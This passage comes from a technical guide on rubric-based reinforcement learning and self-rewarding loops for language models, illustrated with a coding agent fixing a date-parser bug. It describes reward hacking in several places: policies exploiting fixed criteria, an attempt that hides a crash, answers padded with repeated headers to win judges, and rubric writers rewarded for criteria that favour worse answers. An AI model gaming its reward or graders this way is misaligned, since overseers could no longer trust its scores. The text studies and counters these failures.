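That works out to about 5 false claims per answer at the start, 17 after GRPO and 9 after self-distillation. Self-distillation added far fewer false claims than GRPO, but it still nearly doubled the number. The teacher was trying to satisfy a rubric that listed things to include, so it included more.

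The policy can learn only what the starting model already does when given the rubric. Here it picked up about a fifth of the starting model's improvement with the rubric in medicine, and a tenth in science. Rezaei and colleagues suggest measuring that improvement before training, by adding the rubric to the prompt and scoring the answers. For a coding agent, the team should first remove criteria that give away the solution. If the rubric named the faulty function, the teacher would go straight to it, and the policy would learn to guess the function's name instead of searching for the bug.

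## When the comparisons stop carrying information

Sometimes the training score and the reference score both stop rising. By the sixth round, for example, all eight attempts at the date-parser bug might repair the function and run the tests, so the judge picks winners almost at random and the policy's updates cancel out. This can happen because the attempts have become alike, the criteria no longer separate them, the training tasks are now too easy or still too hard, or the judge can't detect the remaining differences. Mislabelled pairs can also flatten both scores, and the remedy is to audit them. Since the remedies differ, the team should find the cause before changing anything.

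### The attempts become alike

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the score gap between chosen and rejected answers over four rounds of self-rewarding training. Llama 3.1 8B wrote seven answers to each prompt, scored them itself, and learned through DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest. GPT-4o-mini rescored both answers from every round, so the measured gap didn't depend on the model's own changing standards. The gap shrank ninefold, and the model's last-layer vectors for the two answers became more similar.

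They argue that this leaves DPO without a gradient. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The bracket holds the direction that makes the winner more probable, minus the direction that makes the loser more probable. Their theorem says that the length of this difference is at most $C\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the two answers' representations and $C$ is a constant for that pair. If the representations meet, the two directions cancel and the update vanishes.

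That is right for answers that are nearly the same text, but the proof is weaker than it looks because the theorem doesn't rule out $C$ growing during training. The proof also treats the map from text to representation as fixed, although training changes it.

Two answers of almost equal quality can still differ greatly in text. DPO uses the label but not the size of the gap, so such a pair still produces a full-sized update, but its label is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the judge's error on the gap between two answers has a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge then picks the better answer 96% of the time when the true gap is 1.8 points, and 58% of the time when it is 0.2. The surplus of right labels over wrong ones falls from 93% of pairs to 16%, so the useful part of the average update shrinks about sixfold, even if each update is as large as before.

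The ninefold figure has a second possible explanation. The model chose the best and worst answers itself, so if its judging got worse, the gap would shrink even if the seven answers stayed just as varied. To tell the two explanations apart, the team can have an outside judge score every attempt in a group and look at the spread of all the scores. For a coding agent, the team can also count the different patches among eight attempts, ignoring formatting. If the count has fallen from six in the first round to two now, the attempts have become more alike.

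Wang and colleagues' remedy takes the two halves of a pair from different versions of the model:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which writes seven more answers.
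4. If the best of those scores higher than the chosen answer, it takes its place. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

Each round contains two DPO runs, so two rounds cost about as much as four ordinary ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B did as follows:

| Training | Rounds | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% |
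| Rejected answers from the initial model, no temporary model | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% |
| Full method | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% |

Nearly all of the raw gain came from the old rejected answers. But the ordinary method was still improving as the gap shrank, with raw win rates of 11.0%, 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7% over the four rounds. The experiment is therefore evidence that wider gaps speed up learning, but it doesn't test whether they restart improvement once it has stopped.

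The gain also varied a lot between models. Qwen2.5-7B nearly doubled its raw win rate, from 18.1% to 35.9%, while Llama 3.1 70B went only from 32.9% to 33.7%. Llama 3.2 3B went from 3.4% to 8.2%, but its length-controlled rate stayed at 3.4%, so longer answers probably explain most of that gain. Wang and colleagues report results from each method's best round, which they chose using the same benchmarks.

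The initial policy still produces attempts like D, which hides the crash, so comparing A with D gives a clear label every round. However, the policy learns nothing from that pair about choosing between A and B. A team could take some of the rejected attempts from the initial policy. For the remaining pairs, it could sample more attempts per task and compare those whose patches differ most.

### Criteria that every attempt meets

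If each attempt meets a criterion with probability 0.98, all eight attempts in a group meet it $0.98^8 \approx 85\%$ of the time. The criterion then adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. Giving the criterion a larger weight doesn't help, because it only makes the constant larger. Even the other 15% of groups may carry no real signal, because a judge that wrongly fails 2% of attempts would produce the same numbers for a criterion the policy always meets.

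Saturation also gives more influence to the criteria that still separate attempts. Suppose all eight attempts meet the date-parser criteria on 29 February, old formats and testing, but only four are easy to read. The rewards are 1 and 8/9. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if readability were the whole rubric. The policy is now learning from readability alone, which has the lowest weight and is the hardest criterion to judge.

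*RuACT* (Rubrics as Adaptive Critics and Teachers, 2026) measured how common such criteria are. During GRPO training of Qwen3-4B on medical questions, all eight answers met the criterion in 35.7% of cases and all eight failed it in 25.2%. Only the remaining 39% of cases separated any answers. The share that separated none stayed at about 60% throughout the 200 steps, so a high share doesn't by itself explain a plateau. A team should record this share from the first round and look for a rise.

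For a saturated criterion, the method writes narrower child criteria. A language model proposes five, seeing only the question and the parent criterion. The judge applies them to the eight answers, and the method keeps up to three that some answers meet and others fail. Parent and children share the parent's weight:

$$R'_{ij}=\frac{w_j}{Z}\left[(1-\lambda)\,e_{ij}+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}e_{ijk}\right]$$

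Here $e_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ meets parent criterion $j$, $e_{ijk}$ is 1 if it meets child $k$, $w_j$ is the parent's weight, $Z$ is the sum of the positive weights, and $\lambda = 0.5$. For example, the parent "runs the relevant tests after the last edit" has a weight of 2 out of 9, and two hypothetical children for it are "runs a test for a year that isn't a leap year" and "runs the full date suite". The parent alone would give 0.222 to every attempt that meets it. With the children added, an attempt that meets the parent and both children still earns 0.222, but one that meets the parent and only the second child earns 0.167.

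The extra differences are useful only if they track quality. On 300 groups of fresh answers, *RuACT* compared the rewards with an independent judge's ratings, counting a tie in the rewards as half right:

| Scoring | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent criteria only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With child criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled child criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

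Without the half-credit for ties, accuracy on the separated pairs is roughly 62%, both with and without the children. So the children separated more pairs at the same modest accuracy. Shuffled children separated even more pairs, but accuracy fell to about 54%, so spreading out the scores is not enough to show that a new criterion is good.

Child criteria also become less useful for comparing answers during training. The share of proposed child criteria that all eight answers already met rose from 43% to 54%, and the method kept only 21% of all candidates. Other methods rewrite the whole rubric instead of splitting single criteria.

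A criterion that every attempt fails needs a different remedy, because there is no good example to reward. Sampling 64 more answers produced at least one success for only 21% of these criteria. Putting the criterion in the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.1% to 91.3%. *RuACT* concludes that the model was capable of the behaviour, but this is too generous for criteria that contain the answer. For example, one published rubric requires a statement that a disease is X-linked recessive, so including that criterion in the prompt gives the model the answer.

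The method gives a frozen copy of the policy up to three failed criteria, and the copy writes an answer guided by them. If that answer outscores all eight ordinary ones, which happened 45% of the time, the policy learns from the copy through self-distillation applied to the policy's best ordinary answer. The self-distillation is much the same as that used by Rezaei and colleagues. The procedure builds on *CriPO: Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* (2026), which, as *RuACT* describes it, also uses unmet criteria to teach the policy and anchors the teaching to the policy's best answer. CriPO has no remedy for saturated criteria.

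Qwen3-4B averaged 59.1% on four medical and scientific benchmarks after this training, compared with 56.5% after ordinary GRPO. Child criteria alone gave 57.3% and teaching alone gave 57.6%. Each result comes from one training run, and the full method used more computation and produced longer answers. A much simpler change, worth trying first, achieved most of the improvement on the two medical benchmarks. Discarding groups in which every answer had the same total reward and sampling replacements raised the average on those two benchmarks from 45.6% to 47.8%, compared with 48.2% for the full method.

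### The tasks run out

A task can stop being useful even if the rubric is good. If tests decide which attempts pass and the policy solves a task with probability $p$, eight attempts include both a pass and a failure with probability

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

If the policy solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% for $p = 0.5$, but only 15% for $p = 0.98$ or $p = 0.02$. Training leaves fewer tasks with intermediate $p$, because moderately hard tasks become easy and tasks that the policy never solves provide no successful attempt to learn from.

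Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, give this as one reason why repeated DPO levels off. They trained models on mathematics problems without known answers. They treated a model's most common answer to each problem as correct, and paired solutions that reached it with solutions that didn't. Llama 3.1 8B received about 160,000 new problems each round. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 55.0% to 55.9%, 56.6%, 57.0%, 57.4% and 57.8% over five rounds. Mathstral-7B was trained on the same 300,000 problems every round, and its accuracy went from 66.7% to 67.8%, 68.6% and then 68.2%.

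The contrast is suggestive, but the two runs also used different models and different problem collections. Jiao and colleagues note that Mathstral's developers had already trained it on the collection used for Llama, so its training probably included those problems. The 0.4-point drop that ended Mathstral's run is small enough to be noise, and its scores on two other mathematics tests rose by 0.1. These are old, small models, and the result is best read as a reason to run the test properly.

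The team can easily set up a controlled test by training two copies of one checkpoint for one round, the first on the old tasks and the second on the same number of new ones. If only the second improves on the validation set, the old tasks were the problem. The team can first count how many training tasks still give mixed results. A fall from 600 to 150 per 1,000 tasks would make the test worthwhile.

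New tasks should be ones the current policy solves only some of the time, so it helps to have the policy try each candidate eight times before adding it. The team can remove tasks the policy always solves from the training set, but should keep a few in the evaluation to check whether the policy forgets how to solve them. For tasks it never solves, the team can rank the failures, as Wu and colleagues did, or give the agent a repository with part of the repair already done. Good new tasks may be hard to find. Jiao and colleagues could not supply new programming problems every round because too few high-quality ones existed.

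### The judge can no longer tell which attempt is better

Self-training depends on a model being better at recognising good work than at producing it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. The gap is wide for a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. It may be narrow for readable code, since a model that doesn't know what makes code readable will struggle to write or recognise it.

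A simple case gives the gap a size. The policy makes two attempts, each correct with probability $p$. When exactly one is correct, the judge picks it with probability $a$. The attempt that the judge picks is then correct with probability $p^2+2p(1-p)a$, which exceeds $p$ by

$$p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $a = 0.8$, choosing the judge's preferred attempt from each pair raises accuracy from 50% to 65%. At $p = 0.9$ the same judge adds only 5.4 points, because most pairs now contain two correct attempts. If the judge's accuracy also falls to 55%, the gain is 0.9 points. This is likely when the policy judges itself, because training removes the mistakes the policy can detect and leaves the rest. By then the remaining date-parser failures may all mishandle the year 1900, an error the judge doesn't detect.

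The team can measure the judge's accuracy $a$ on current pairs in which one attempt passed and the other failed, with the test results hidden, and run the same judge on pairs from the first round. If accuracy is still 85% on the old pairs but 57% on the new ones, the judge hasn't changed and the differences have become harder to see. The team should then try a stronger judge on the new pairs. If it gets 75% right, the team should replace the judge. If it also does little better than chance, the team needs evidence that no judge can get by reading, such as results from more tests. Another option is to train the judge along with the policy, as Meta-Rewarding does.

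There is some evidence that a policy can keep improving after its labels stop improving. In programming experiments by Jiao and colleagues, the policy made its own test cases by running many of its programs and taking the most common output as correct. Checked against a known solution, 62.7% of these test cases were right in the first round and 66.8% in both the second and third, compared with 82.4% of test cases made with GPT-4o's help. The policy's score on a set of programming problems still rose from 18.0% to 19.1% in the third round, though that round also added new problems.

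Results with a stronger judge are also mixed. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-judging with Auto-J 13B, a separate model trained to evaluate answers, the best raw win rate of ordinary self-rewarding rose from 19.7% to 28.9%, but the best length-controlled rate rose only from 19.9% to 21.4%. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

An extreme form of self-judging uses no verdicts. DPO expresses reward through the policy's own probabilities, so a trained policy can score an answer by how much more probable the answer is under it than under the previous version. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used these scores to label new pairs and ran DPO again. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 8.0 points for one 2023–24 model and 9.4 for another. The method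 needed a length penalty, without which the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. It also needed continued training on some pairs from the first DPO run, which came from a public dataset that another AI model had labelled.

Those outside labels matter because the score itself contains little new information. In round $t$, it is

$$r_t(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}$$

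For a reward $r_t$ and a starting policy $\pi_{t-1}$, the best policy under the usual drift penalty is proportional to $\pi_{t-1}\,e^{r_t/\beta}$. Substituting the score gives

$$\log\pi_t=\log\pi_{t-1}+\big(\log\pi_{t-1}-\log\pi_{t-2}\big)+\text{constant}$$

Without the two safeguards, a perfect optimiser would repeat its last step. Repeating it helps as long as that step went in the right direction but not far enough. After that, the loop cannot detect that it has gone too far. Jiao and colleagues cite this work among the cases in which repeated DPO levels off after several rounds.

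The theory by Fu and colleagues seems to promise something better, since it says that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. Let $y^*$ be the answer that the policy finds most probable. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each, the share of tasks on which the policy gives $y^*$ a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{F+S\,q^{\,T-1}}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n},\qquad F=c^{-1/2},\quad S=\kappa_0^{1/2},\quad q=(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-1/2}$$

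Here $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1/\pi_0(y^*\mid x)$ over tasks for the starting policy, so it is large when that policy is uncertain. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability the policy gives its most likely answer on any task in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its most likely and second most likely answers. The theorem assumes both are positive and that the model can represent the best policy for each round's objective. The starting policy's contribution, $S\,q^{\,T-1}$, shrinks with every round but the floor $F$ doesn't, which matches the common pattern of early gains followed by a plateau.

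The definitions allow much less improvement than the formula suggests. Because $c$ also covers the starting policy, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and $S$ is never larger than $F$, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. With $c = 0.01$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\kappa_0$ at its maximum of 100, the numerator is 20 after one round, 13.0 after two and 10.9 after three, and it can't fall below 10. For agents, $c$ would be tiny. Even if every token of a 1,000-token attempt has a probability of 0.99, the whole attempt's probability is about 0.00004.

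The theorem is consistent with a loop that levels off or even gets worse. Its reward is the log-probability of an answer, whereas Chen and colleagues use the change in log-probability since the last version. Under the theorem, a confident wrong answer also counts as a success. Such success may even bring the plateau sooner. If a policy gives one answer a probability of 0.95, eight samples will all be that answer 66% of the time, leaving no differences to compare.

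### Has the policy reached what the task allows?

A plateau can also mean that little is left to improve. To check this, the team can sample 64 attempts at each validation task and use the hidden tests to pick the best. Suppose a single attempt solves 40% of the tasks. If the best of 64 solves 65%, the policy can already produce better work than it usually does, so the loop is failing to find or reinforce that work, and the causes above are worth investigating. If the best of 64 solves only 41%, more comparisons between the policy's own attempts are unlikely to help. Attempts from a stronger model could still show the policy something new, because the limit may lie in the policy rather than the task.

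Only a comparison with outside work can show that the task itself is what limits improvement. The team can have an expert or a stronger model do the same tasks, then ask people to compare the results with the agent's without knowing which is which. If they clearly prefer the outside work, the agent has room to improve. If they show no preference, the sample must be large enough to support a conclusion, because 50 comparisons leave an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way in the preference rate. Hidden tests can also mislead, because a test that rejects correct repairs keeps the score below 100% however good the policy is.

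When every attempt meets every criterion in a rubric, that is poor evidence that the agent can't improve further. In *RuACT*'s probe, an independent judge scored answers from 0 to 1 on a single criterion and found differences in 71% of the cases where all eight answers had met it. Some of those differences may be noise, because any difference counted. The team can measure the noise by having the judge score one attempt eight times. If the scores of eight different attempts vary no more than those repeat scores, and people can't tell the attempts from expert work, the team should stop training on these tasks and switch to harder ones.

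## Varying and renewing the rubric

A policy trained on the same criteria for hundreds of steps can learn superficial ways to meet each one. A team can make this harder by scoring a different part of the rubric at each step, or by adding and retiring criteria as the policy's attempts change. Both approaches aim to make the rubric more diverse, which is different from making it longer.

### Measuring diversity

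*Rubric Dropout* includes a medical rubric with 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the answer to give the peak as ages 2 to 3, and another requires the same interval in a separate sentence. Three more cover how rare the injury becomes in older children. Grouping the criteria by wording leaves only five groups, so an answer can earn a lot of credit by repeating a few facts.

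Starting from the faults the rubric should catch works better. Suppose reviewers find ten kinds of fault in recent attempts at the date-parser bug, and the rubric leads the judge to mark attempts down for five of them. The rubric's *coverage* is then 50%. If it already requires running the tests, adding "verifies the fix" and "shows the test output" makes it longer but probably catches nothing new. Adding "leaves unrelated files alone" raises coverage to 60% if unrelated edits were among the other five faults.

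*Overlap* between criteria is easiest to measure from their wording. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, turn each criterion $k$ into an embedding $e_k$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distances over all pairs:

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{1}{2}\,\underset{k<l}{\text{average}}\big(1-\cos(e_k,e_l)\big)$$

The cosine is near 1 for two criteria with similar meanings, so a rubric with repetitive criteria scores near 0. But adding an irrelevant criterion, such as "The commit message rhymes" in the date-parser rubric, would also raise the score, because its meaning is far from that of every other criterion.

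Verdicts are better evidence than wording that two criteria overlap. If every attempt gets the same verdict on "runs the relevant tests" as on "verifies the fix", the correlation between the two criteria is 1, however differently they are worded. The correlation is undefined if all attempts get the same verdict on either criterion, so the team needs groups where some attempts pass each criterion and others fail it.

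For a whole rubric, the team can drop a random half of the criteria and calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the remaining half's scores and the full scores. Dropping that half removes a share $1-\rho^2$ of the variation in reward. This share would be 50% if the criteria were uncorrelated and equally variable. *Rubric Dropout* measured about 20% on answers to eight science questions, so a random half of those criteria accounted for roughly 80% of the variation.

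When a model revises the rubric, it can reword every criterion without changing what the rubric rewards. To check for this, the team can score 200 stored pairs with the old and new versions. If both versions prefer the same attempt in 98% of the pairs, the revision has changed little on those attempts. The revision may still matter for a new kind of fault, so some of the pairs should come from the latest round.

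### Scoring a random part of the rubric

The cheapest change is to ignore part of the rubric at each training step. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random fraction $f$ of the criteria, always keeps at least three, and scores attempts on the rest:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the attempt meets it, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is kept this time. The judge grades the whole rubric in one call, so dropout needs no extra calls. Evaluation always uses every criterion.

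All attempts in a group must be scored on the same subset of criteria, called a *mask*. Suppose two identical attempts at the date-parser bug meet every criterion except running the tests. If the first attempt's mask drops the testing criterion and the second's drops readability, they score 1 and $6/8 = 0.75$, respectively. In a group of two, GRPO would then give them advantages of +1 and −1. A shared mask avoids this, and the team draws a new one for the next step.

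The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with 16 answers per question. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria. Every 20 steps, two judges graded the policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The judges were gpt-4o-mini, which was also the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as the reference and costs about 20 times as much per token.

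Without dropout, the reference score of the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. A constant bias in either judge couldn't cause this divergence, but it could occur if the reference judge's errors changed with the policy's style. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak, and by the end every answer reached the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

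Dropout reduced the late decline in most settings. These are average reference scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Subject and model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8B | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4B | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
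| Science, 1.7B | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropping criteria from the rubric raised scores by at most 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The smallest medical model gained nothing at 50% dropout, and the largest scored 27.7% at 60%, half a point lower than without dropout. At such high rates, the remaining criteria may no longer cover what makes an answer good.

A repeated run makes the medical gains look doubtful. Nearly every setting had only one training run, but the 4-billion-parameter medical model had two at 50% dropout. The first, shown in the table, scored 26.2%, while the second averaged 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. If two runs of the same method can differ by 3 points, none of the medical gains is clearly larger than chance variation. The 7-point science gain is more convincing, though it also comes from single runs.

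Dropout also helped less than early stopping. The 8-billion-parameter science policies still lost 18.0 points from their peak with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Without dropout, the best checkpoint scored 67.5%, ten points above the best late average with dropout. Choosing the highest of many checkpoints inflates that figure somewhat, but a team that measures its reference score often should still rely mainly on early stopping. Dropout is most useful when the reference score is impractical to measure often and training may run past the peak.

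The proposed explanation is that dropout makes it harder to profit from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Let $u$ be an attempt's weighted lead over its group's average before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and let $\delta_k$ be its lead on criterion $k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{masked}}]=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \text{Var}(u_{\text{masked}})=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

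Suppose one attempt leads by 6 because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 on each of six criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both lead by 3 on average. But the first attempt's lead is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of only 1.2, so the policy gets a noisier signal from the first. This noise averages out over many steps, so the formula doesn't establish that dropout prevents reward hacking, and *Rubric Dropout* presents the formula only as motivation. The formula also omits the mask's effect on GRPO's division.

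The effect could disappear in a loop with a preference model. A model fitted to verdicts from many random subsets would learn roughly their average, and the policy would again train against a fixed score. To avoid this, the team could fit several preference models to different subsets and use a different one at each step, or add a masked rubric score directly to the reward. The policies in *Rubric Dropout* trained directly on rubric scores, so its results don't cover either arrangement.

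Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate attempts may not help. POW3R, which does this, averaged 27.0% on medical questions, compared with 28.2% for unchanged weights. This may be because attempts differ most on criteria that the policy is starting to exploit. The gap is small, however, and the version tested lacked POW3R's usual smoothing across visits to a question.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

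Independent dropout works poorly when several criteria reward the same behaviour. Suppose the date-parser rubric requires testing in three criteria: "runs the relevant tests", "verifies the fix" and "shows passing test output". If each drops out independently with probability 0.5, the requirement disappears with probability $0.5^3 = 0.125$. In the other 87.5% of steps, at least one criterion still rewards testing. Dropping a fixed number of criteria is slightly worse, since dropping exactly 6 of 12 removes all three only 9% of the time. If the three drop out as a block, the requirement disappears with probability 0.5.

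*Block Dropout*, from the same paper, groups the criteria into blocks once, before training. It links criteria whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62 and breaks up blocks that grow too large. At each training step, it drops whole blocks until it has removed about half of the rubric's weight.

Similar wording doesn't always mean the same requirement. In a rubric about rolling a die, the method groups identifying the multiples of 5 with identifying the odd numbers, although an answer could get one right and the other wrong. It separates listing the outcomes 2, 4 and 6 from counting three favourable outcomes, although an answer that does the first will nearly always do the second. Grouping criteria into blocks by their verdicts would avoid this. In a replay of stored verdicts, such blocks cut the average correlation between a dropped criterion and its closest surviving match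 from 41% to 7%. The training runs used blocks based on wording, so 7% is a best case for them.

Block Dropout beat independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But the 2.8-point lead comes from repeated runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and Block Dropout was 1.1 points behind in the earlier pair. The probability argument is a better reason to use blocks than these results. A coding team with 20 or 30 criteria can group them by hand, then check the groups against its stored verdicts.

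### Adding criteria from current attempts

Dropout can't catch a fault the rubric doesn't cover. Repairing the rubric before training, as *RubricArmor* does, can't anticipate every fault training will produce. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) therefore use a method called OnlineRubrics to look for missing criteria in the policy's current answers.

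In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this, but one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid, and the rubric scores them equally. Comparing the answers reveals the difference, which can then become a criterion.

For each training question, OnlineRubrics works as follows:

1. The current policy and a *control* each write eight answers. The control is either the initial model or the policy from the previous step.
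2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. Each criterion must come from something in the answers.
3. The system merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria, and adds them to the human-written rubric.
4. A judge scores the policy's answers with the enlarged rubric, and GRPO updates the policy.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On general questions, it scored as follows:

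| Training | Score on human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Plus criteria found in single answers | 62.9 | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the initial model | 62.7 | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

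The new criteria helped even on evaluation rubrics that didn't contain them. Comparing answers was hardly better than reading them one at a time on those rubrics, but it produced a clearly higher raw win rate. Length accounts for much of the raw gain. Training on human-written rubrics plus comparisons with the previous policy raised the raw win rate by 25 points over the untrained model, but raised the length-controlled rate by only 2.2 points.

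Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, the rubric contains some of them with the correct weights, and the missing ones have weights $w_I$. Then the error in the policy's gradient is at most

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}}-g_{\text{rubric}}\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

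where $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute weights. If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, finding the first lowers this sum from 5 to 2. The result doesn't cover a new criterion that is wrong or has the wrong weight, and a model that invents criteria at every step will sometimes produce both.

Ding and colleagues retested OnlineRubrics and got much worse results. They trained Qwen3 models on medical questions and measured the share of available points the models earned on HealthBench's hard cases. The 4-billion-parameter model earned 22.5% before training, 27.8% after training on fixed rubrics, and 8.0% after training with OnlineRubrics. With the 8-billion-parameter model, OnlineRubrics raised the score from 25.9% to 37.7%, no better than the 38.3% from fixed rubrics. Each result comes from a single run by the developers of a competing method, so the retest doesn't overturn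 the original findings, but it is a reason to test OnlineRubrics on a small run first.

DR Tulu, a 2025 system for writing long research answers, also used evolving rubrics. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) groups it with methods that prompt an off-the-shelf model to write criteria instead of training one to do so.

For the date parser, the team could compare attempts from the latest policy with attempts from the last accepted one. If the new attempts often rewrite the whole module, the comparison should produce a criterion about unrelated edits. A person should approve that criterion before it enters the rubric, since the model may describe the difference correctly but reward the worse behavior.

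### Training the rubric writer with the policy

A prompted rubric writer doesn't learn which of its criteria helped. Rubric-ARM trains its writer, but on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Three systems from 2026 instead train the writer on answers from the changing policy, which raises the question of what stops the two from drifting together.

| System | What earns the writer a reward | What stays fixed |
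| --- | --- | --- |
| EvoLM | a wider gap between the judge's scores for newer and older answers | the judge |
| EvoRubrics | differing scores, varied criteria, resemblance to existing rubrics, and useful advice | the judge and the existing rubrics |
| DynamicRubric | criteria that split the current answers, and agreement with a known ranking | the judge and the ranked answers |

EvoLM, the system from Li and colleagues, uses one Qwen3-8B model as both policy and writer and trains the two roles in turn, 50 steps at a time. Its main way of building pairs treats a current answer $a^+$ as better than an answer $a^-$ from 20 to 100 steps earlier. If the judge's scores under the new rubric are $J(a^+)$ and $J(a^-)$, the writer's reward is

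$$0.7\,\big(J(a^+)-J(a^-)\big)+0.3\,F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format. If the judge gives the newer answer 0.8 and the older one 0.5, the reward is $0.21 + 0.3 = 0.51$. Without the format term, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%.

The weak point is the assumption that newer answers are better. In the medical run from *Rubric Dropout*, average quality fell after step 240. A writer trained on pairs from that period would earn more reward for criteria that favour the worse answers. In the coding example, if the policy has started running the same test ten times, the writer could earn reward for requiring repeated runs. The frozen judge doesn't prevent this, because it applies whatever criteria the writer gives it. A safer version would use an older attempt as the loser only if tests show, or people agree, that the newer one is better.

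EvoLM's policy averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for a policy trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 67.5% for one trained on rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B. The gains came mostly from the two programming tests. One of them, HumanEval+, accounts for about 2.3 of the 2.6 points over GPT-4.1's rubrics. Together they account for the whole lead over Qwen3-8B's rubrics, which led to a slightly higher average on the other ten benchmarks. Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it gave 68.3%, so writing new rubrics as the policy changed may have added a point.

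The trained writer's rubrics became more specific but not longer. The share of criteria containing an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%, while most rubrics kept three or four criteria. For one geometry problem, the writer put 80% of the weight on a criterion that gave the answer, 144. Such a criterion makes judging easy, but it leaves the hard work of solving the problem to the writer. If the writer gets the answer wrong, the judge will reward the policy for making the same mistake.

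EvoRubrics updates the policy and the writer at every step. The policy writes several answers, the writer produces several rubrics, and the judge scores every answer under every rubric. Each answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. The writer's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- the standard deviation of a rubric's scores across the answers;
- the wording diversity defined above;
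- the rubric's similarity to an existing rubric for the question, as rated by the judge;
- the improvement, measured with the existing rubric, after the policy revises its answers using the new one.

The last two parts keep the writer close to what people or a stronger model originally asked for, but they also limit what it can discover. If the writer adds a useful criterion for a fault that the existing rubric omits, that criterion earns nothing for resemblance, and it counts toward the fourth part only if fixing the fault also raises the old score.

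On HealthBench's hard cases, Qwen3-4B earned 36.6% of the available points with EvoRubrics, compared with 27.8% after training on the fixed rubrics. Removing parts of the writer's reward lowered the score to between 29.1% and 34.5%. Each result comes from a single run, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation.

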